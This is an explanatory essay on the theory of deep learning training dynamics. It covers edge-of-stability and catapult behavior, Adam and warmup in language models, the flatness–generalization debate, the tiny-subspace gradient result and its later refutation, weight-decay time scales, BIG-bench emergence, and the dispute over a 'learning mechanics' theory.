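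When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image network on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping η below 2/2,227.6 throughout would take at least 16,622 steps, while training with η = 0.16 took 329. By the rule 2/λ₀ ≈ 0.32, a learning rate of 0.16 is in the lazy phase, but the network leaves the lazy regime once its sharpness passes 2/0.16 = 12.5. The phase diagram therefore describes the beginning of training and can be a poor guide to the rest. Very wide networks are an exception, since their sharpness rises less.

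A catapult begins with the curvature above 2/η and brings it down, whereas the edge of stability is reached from below. Cohen and colleagues suggested that the second could be "a never-ending series of micro-catapults". Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee later derived a pair of equations for it:

x → (1 − ηλ) x

λ → λ + η(a − bx²)

Here x is the displacement along the direction of greatest curvature, λ is the sharpness, bx² is the reduction in λ caused by large oscillations, and a is the rate at which λ would rise without them. If a is positive, λ climbs to 2/η, x starts to grow and pushes λ back down, and the cycle repeats. The one-example model with target 0 has the reduction but not the steady rise, so its curvature falls once and stays low. In the run above, it ended at 0.15, far below 2/η = 1.33. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*,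 Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out the same contrast between two-layer models, which often finish well below the threshold, and deep networks, which finish just under it.

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) compares several optimizers and concludes that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level where it would stabilize. That fits the idea that sharpness can approach a single threshold from below or above.

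### Adaptive optimizers and language models

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Stability then depends on the Hessian after the same rescaling. Developers also start with a tiny learning rate and raise it over the first part of training, a practice called warmup. In *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2024) found that warmup helps mainly by letting the network tolerate a larger final learning rate. When η rises slightly above the stability threshold, small catapults lower the curvature until training is stable again. With Adam, the rescaled curvature typically starts high, so it has to fall a long way. Kalra and Barkeshli also estimated the initial curvature by searching for the learning rate that sets off a catapult. They then started warmup from that rate, which saved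 many steps and sometimes made warmup unnecessary.

Two studies from 2026 looked for the edge of stability in language models. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs. The runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, on models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a local quadratic approximation and simulated training at several learning rates. They first had to cancel out directions in which the loss curves downward, since these make a quadratic approximation diverge at any learning rate. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Training was often at the edge of stability, but not at small batch sizes or after large cuts in the learning rate.

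Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, dispute the result for small batches. They trained a 150-million-parameter model at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024, and varied both the batch size and the learning rate in their simulations. Most of training was within a factor of two of the edge at every batch size, but at batch sizes of 1 and 64 the instability came from noise in the gradients. They argue that Cai and colleagues missed this because their simulations ran for at most 50 steps, which cover very little text when batches are small. Varying both is the better test of where the instability comes from, though Meterez and colleagues applied it to only one model size.

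Meterez and colleagues also linearized their model at intermediate checkpoints, much as Lewkowycz and colleagues had done after a catapult. At batch size 64 with a decaying learning rate, a linear approximation made 20% of the way through training failed almost immediately, but one made at 90% predicted the remaining fall in the loss to within 10%. Language models can become nearly linear too, but much later in training than the small digit network, which took ten steps.

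### Do flatter minima generalize better?

Lewkowycz and colleagues expected the catapult phase to improve generalization because it ends in flatter minima. They relied on an older hypothesis that a network generalizes better if small changes to its parameters barely raise the training loss. Cohen and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming a link between sharpness and generalization.

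The evidence linking sharpness to generalization is mixed, and later papers cite the same study for opposite conclusions. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large 2020 comparison by Yiding Jiang and coauthors as showing that sharpness-based measures correlate best with generalization. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) cites the same comparison as evidence that sharpness and generalization have little correlation. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), a 2023 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and coauthors found a strong correlation only for particular combinations of architecture and dataset.

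Another problem is that sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled. In the one-example model, multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but if |u|² and |v|² both start at n, it raises λ from 2 to about 100. Laurent Dinh and coauthors showed in 2017 that the same kind of rescaling can make good deep networks arbitrarily sharp. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a different measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization. Rescaling can't account for all the counterexamples, however. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that networks trained with standard aids to generalization, such as weight penalties and altered copies of the training images, often end in sharper minima and can perform better there.

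Researchers still design training methods that seek flat minima, including for fine-tuning language models, but recent evidence does not support flatness as a general explanation of good generalization. Where the two go together, small weights may be the reason, a possibility that *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* raises for problems in which flat minima lie close to solutions of small norm. The one-example model cannot separate the effect of flatness from that of small weights, because its λ is the squared length of the weights divided by n.

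## Two regularities of training, and how far they predict a model's behavior

Gur-Ari's two empirical regularities began with measurements on ordinary networks, and the theory came afterwards, whereas the expansion in width and the phase diagram both began with a model simple enough to solve. One regularity concerns the direction of the gradient, and the other how long a network takes to reach its best accuracy when training penalizes large weights.

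### The gradient and the steepest directions

In a classification problem with k classes, the Hessian typically has about k large eigenvalues, and the rest are close to zero. The eigenvectors for the k largest eigenvalues span the top, or dominant, subspace, and the directions perpendicular to it form the bulk. For a network that sorts images into ten classes, the top subspace has ten dimensions, while the bulk may have millions.

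In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) reported that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the top subspace. Gur-Ari was then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and had not yet joined Google. They split the gradient g into a top part and a bulk part and measured the fraction

f_top = |g_top|² / |g|²

This fraction started small and rose to nearly 1 early in training, both in a fully connected network on MNIST and in two image networks on CIFAR-10. The top subspace also changed slowly. After about 100 steps, it overlapped substantially with the top subspace found much later, while the subspace of the next ten eigenvectors soon drifted away.

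Eigenvectors of a huge matrix are expensive to compute, so for a wider survey Gur-Ari and colleagues used a cheaper quantity:

overlap(g, Hg) = gᵀHg / (|g| |Hg|)

Here H is the Hessian, and the overlap is the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and Hg. A random direction in the full parameter space has an overlap near zero. A random direction in a ten-dimensional top subspace with eigenvalues in the ratio 1 : 2 : … : 10 typically has an overlap of 55/√(10 × 385) = 0.89. A measured overlap of about 0.89 therefore suggests that the gradient lies mostly in the top subspace. The figures below are averages over the last 1,000 steps of training.

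| Data | Model | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax (no hidden layer) | 0.96 |
| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | Convolutional | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, trained with Adam | 0.89 |
| Noisy sine wave (regression) | Fully connected | 0.99 |

The alignment appears even when a network trains on random labels, which it can only memorize, so the alignment does not show that the network has learned anything general.

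The paper's title comes from a simple argument. A small step −ηg changes the loss by about −η|g|². If nearly all of |g|² comes from the top subspace, the step −ηg_top alone should lower the loss almost as much. Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded that gradient descent "may happen mostly in this subspace".

### Training without the top subspace

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested that conclusion directly in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* They trained networks with stochastic gradient descent until the top part made up over 95% of the gradient's length. They then continued training with only the top part or only the bulk part of each update, recomputing the top subspace as they went. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the top part, but fell as fast as in ordinary training when they kept only the bulk part. Training was far from finished at the switch, when accuracy was about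 53% for a convolutional network on a subset of CIFAR-10 and 69% for a transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences.

A model with two parameters explains how the large part of the gradient can be useless. Song and colleagues took the loss

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

which is a valley with steep walls along x and a gently sloping floor along y. To imitate random batches, they added or subtracted 100xy at random at each step. With η = 0.0001, a step is

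x → 0.9x ± 0.01y

y → 0.9999y ± 0.01x

Without noise, x would quickly shrink to zero, but noise keeps it at a typical size of 0.023y. The gradient of L then has a component of about 23y along x and one of y along y, so the x direction, up the valley wall, accounts for 99.8% of its squared length. By the simple argument, each step should lower the loss by 0.053y² through x and by only 0.0001y² through y. But on average the noise in x raises the loss by as much as the movement in x lowers it, so only the reduction through y accumulates, even though it is some 500 times smaller. If updates are restricted to x, y doesn't change and the loss stays level, whereas updates restricted to y keep lowering the loss.

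If this explanation is right, the alignment should disappear when the noise is removed. Song and colleagues switched an MNIST network from random batches to the full training set, at a small learning rate, and the top fraction fell to nearly zero. It returned when they switched back. At larger learning rates, full-batch training reaches the edge of stability, where oscillations across the valley produce the alignment instead, but the bulk part of the gradient still reduced the loss.

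The 2018 measurement was therefore correct, and Song and colleagues reproduced it, but the inference from it was wrong because an estimate based on one small step leaves out the progress that noise undoes.

Later work has repeated the result and linked the top subspace to stability and curvature. In *BSFA* (2025), changing the size of the top part of the updates barely affected the speed of convergence, but shrinking it made training smoother and more stable. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports that updates confined to the top subspace also stalled or diverged when several machines trained separately and periodically averaged their parameters. In *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations*, random movement along the steep directions of the top subspace produces an average force toward regions where those directions are less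 steep. This fits the role of the largest eigenvalue in the phase diagram.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), however, reports that bulk-only training, which discards the top part altogether, often diverges at larger learning rates when used from the first step, though runs that don't diverge often match or beat ordinary training. Song and colleagues began their experiments only after ordinary training had brought the network into the valley.

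The distinction between the top subspace and the bulk may also help explain why some optimizers are fast. Song and colleagues measured an effective learning rate in each subspace, meaning how far an update moves along the part of the gradient in that subspace, relative to the size of that part. For the transformer, plain gradient descent had a rate of 0.01 in both subspaces, while Adam with momentum had a rate of 0.0004 in the top subspace and 2.66 in the bulk. Across their settings, training was faster when the rate in the bulk was higher.

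### How long to train with a weight penalty

A common way to restrain a network is to add ½β|θ|² to the loss, where β is the L2 coefficient. The penalty pulls every weight toward zero. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, measured how many steps a network needs to reach its highest test accuracy. For networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly, they found

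t* ≈ c/β

The constant c depends on the architecture, the data and the other training settings. With plain stochastic gradient descent, t* is proportional to 1/(ηβ), where η is the learning rate. This relation held as ηβ varied over six orders of magnitude.

With a fixed training budget, an intermediate β gives the best accuracy, because a network with a smaller β has not reached its peak accuracy when the budget runs out. If the length of training instead grows as 1/β, accuracy improves as β falls and then levels off. This improvement can require much longer training. The longest runs took 5,000 epochs, or passes through the data, compared with the usual 300 or so for such networks.

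The formula can be used to choose β with little compute. A large penalty makes accuracy peak early, at a poor value, but the time of the peak is enough to measure c. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for two epochs at β = 0.01. Accuracy peaked after about 0.66 of an epoch, so c ≈ 0.66 × 0.01 = 0.0066. For a budget of T epochs at a constant learning rate, the predicted β is c/T. Over budgets from 50 to 2,000 epochs, the predicted values gave nearly the same accuracy as tuned ones.

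Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari guessed that accuracy should peak at the first drop. In a 200-epoch run with the first drop at epoch 60, this gives β = 0.0066/60 ≈ 0.0001. With this value the network reached an accuracy of 0.960, compared with 0.967 at the tuned value of 0.0005. The predicted β was too small by a factor of five, and the network made about a fifth more mistakes. By the same formula, the tuned value would make accuracy peak near epoch 13, so timing the peak for epoch 60 was not the best choice here. The formula narrows a search that might otherwise cover several powers of ten, but some tuning is still needed.

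They also tried changing β during training. Their automatic schedule starts at 0.1 and divides β by ten whenever the training loss or training error rises. At a constant learning rate, networks trained faster and reached higher accuracy with this schedule than with the best fixed β. When the learning rate also followed a schedule, a tuned constant β did better.

### Why the time scale is 1/β

The explanation comes from infinitely wide networks. Consider a network whose output is multiplied by αᵈ when all its weights are multiplied by α, such as a ReLU network with d layers and no bias terms. Under the penalty alone, every weight shrinks as e^(−βt). The output then shrinks as e^(−dβt) and its gradients as e^(−(d−1)βt). The kernel is a product of two gradients, so it shrinks twice as fast as they do. At infinite width nothing else changes the kernel, which gives

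dΘ/dt = −2(d − 1)βΘ

The proof assumes the correlation-function conjecture. With squared loss, the outputs follow

df(x)/dt = −e^(−2(d−1)βt) Σ Θ₀(x, x′) (f(x′) − y′) − dβ f(x)

The first term pulls the outputs toward the targets but weakens as the kernel decays, while the second keeps its strength and pulls them toward zero. For example, with d = 2 and β = 0.01, suppose a single training example has an initial kernel value of 1, a target of 1 and an initial output of 0. The output is 0.98 at t = 10, 0.88 at t = 100, 0.58 at t = 200 and 0.06 at t = 400. A linear model has d = 1 and a constant kernel, so its output settles at 0.99 under the same penalty.

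In a real dataset, patterns with small eigenvalues take longer to learn. The network keeps learning them until the decay sets in, at a time of order 1/β, so Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari expected performance to peak around then. A two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000 followed the theory until after its training loss had reached its minimum. It later departed from the theory, which they attributed to its finite width. The theory explains why the time of peak performance has the form c/β, but the value of c still has to be measured in a short run.

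### The same time scale in language models

Recent work on language models uses a time scale of the same form. These models usually train with AdamW, which applies weight decay by directly multiplying the weights by 1 − ηβ at each step. The current weights are then a running average of past updates, and updates older than about 1/(ηβ) steps have mostly faded. At a typical β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, that is about 33,000 steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) concludes that with K times as much data, β should be K times smaller, which is the same scaling as β = c/T.

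*Power Lines* (2025) bases its scaling laws for weight decay on this time scale, and *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) sets β = ω/T with a constant ω that stayed the same across model sizes. The formula also predicts the direction of a result in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), where most runs with a weight decay of 0.5 beat those with 0.1 at every training length except the longest, 16.8 billion tokens.

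Both *Straight to Zero* and *Power Lines* credit the running-average view to a 2024 paper by Xi Wang and Laurence Aitchison, who reached it in a different way from Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, so the matching formula isn't evidence that the 2020 paper influenced current practice. The quantities also differ, since Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari measured when accuracy peaks, while Wang and Aitchison described how long an update continues to affect the weights.

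*Logarithmic-time Schedules* reports that a weight decay coefficient that falls during training consistently beats a constant one, which revives the idea behind the automatic schedule of 2020. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) lowers the coefficient in proportion to the learning rate. In its experiments, the weights stayed nearly the same size, whereas with a constant coefficient their size had fallen about 60% from its peak by the time the learning rate reached a tenth of its maximum.

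The time scale also affects what a model retains. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tests finished models on their own training data and relates the loss on each batch to when the model saw it. The shape of the resulting curve depends mainly on the AdamW time scale. The curve helps developers decide when in a run to use their best data, but it doesn't predict what the model will be able to do with that data.

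### From training curves to what a model can do

Everything the team predicted up to 2020 was a property of training: a drift in the kernel, a threshold, a curvature, a number of steps, an average accuracy. Researchers ask other questions about a language model, such as whether it can do arithmetic or follow an argument. In the Modern CTO interview, Gur-Ari called GPT-3 a "revelation" because researchers could experiment by talking to it. They could give it a task, look at the answer and immediately try a variation, without training a network from scratch each time. The method changed along with the subject, since these experiments need no theory of how training produced the model.

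In 2022 Gur-Ari and several hundred coauthors published *Beyond the Imitation Game*, which introduced BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models. They tested models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. Average performance improved with size. Performance on tasks that relied heavily on knowledge or memorization tended to improve gradually and predictably. On some other tasks, it stayed near the minimum until models reached a certain size, then improved abruptly. These tasks often required several steps or had a scoring rule that gave no credit for nearly correct answers.

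Simple arithmetic shows how a smooth trend can look abrupt. Suppose a task requires five correct steps in a row, and three models of increasing size get each step right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They complete the whole task 3%, 17% and 59% of the time. Deriving these scores from the trend in the average loss also requires knowing how the task breaks into steps and how each step improves. Theories of scaling laws, including the one that grew out of the expansion in width, describe the loss.

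### The dispute over a scientific theory

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that research like that of Gur-Ari's team is becoming a science, which they call learning mechanics. The fourteen authors include Arthur Jacot, known for work on the neural tangent kernel, and Jeremy Cohen, known for work on the edge of stability. They want a theory that starts from the rules of training and makes quantitative predictions about a network's training process, internal representations, final weights and performance. It should predict averages and other aggregate statistics, and experiments should be able to refute it. It should also greatly reduce the need to tune settings by trial and error, help developers design datasets and give AI safety work a firmer foundation.

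Their evidence includes solvable models, infinite limits and simple empirical laws, and they cite the catapult mechanism as an early demonstration of how training can escape divergence. They prefer the infinite-width limit that allows feature learning to the lazy one, and their best practical example comes from it. Under the maximal update parameterization, a way of scaling initial weights and learning rates, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as a network gets wider, so developers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

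Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws for realistic settings, and they regard such a prediction as a decisive test. They also hypothesize, more broadly, that practical networks approximate infinite ones and that the differences due to finite size generally make performance worse. Finding a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute this hypothesis.

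They answer the objection that a model's high-level behavior is what matters with an analogy. Learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks its biology, and the study of capabilities, personality and goals its psychology. They place their own theory farthest from psychology and expect researchers to need all three. This is a reasonable defense of the research, but it implies that even a successful learning mechanics would not by itself predict how a particular model behaves.

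A sceptical reply, *Quick Paper Review*, accepts that some theory will probably emerge but doubts that it will be broad or useful. It argues that the field has mostly explained phenomena that experimenters already knew, and that engineers who train language models have found little use for it. It makes an exception for the scaling of learning rates, but adds that one could derive the same rules by experiment or from a toy model. Its sharpest criticism is that learning mechanics offers no hope of identifying the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network.

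The criticism that the work described here explains only what was already known is too strong, because the threshold 2/λ₀ and the coefficient c/T both came from measurements made before or early in training and could be used to predict something about what followed. It is harder to answer the criticism that the work has limited use, given the factor of five in the L2 prediction and the failure of the tiny-subspace argument. The reviewer softened within days, after reading more of the work on infinite width, and credited it with cumulative progress and predictions that experiments had confirmed, but still thought it far from established that a theory would explain why networks generalize or which features they learn.

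One commenter on the review suggested that if a sophisticated theory of learning explains so little about leading language models, the missing part may be a theory of data. The reviewer replied that it was already clear in 2016, from neural networks' ability to memorize random labels, that generalization depends on what they are trained to learn. He or she saw no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful. Simon and colleagues think both theories are necessary and list the structure of natural data among their open problems.
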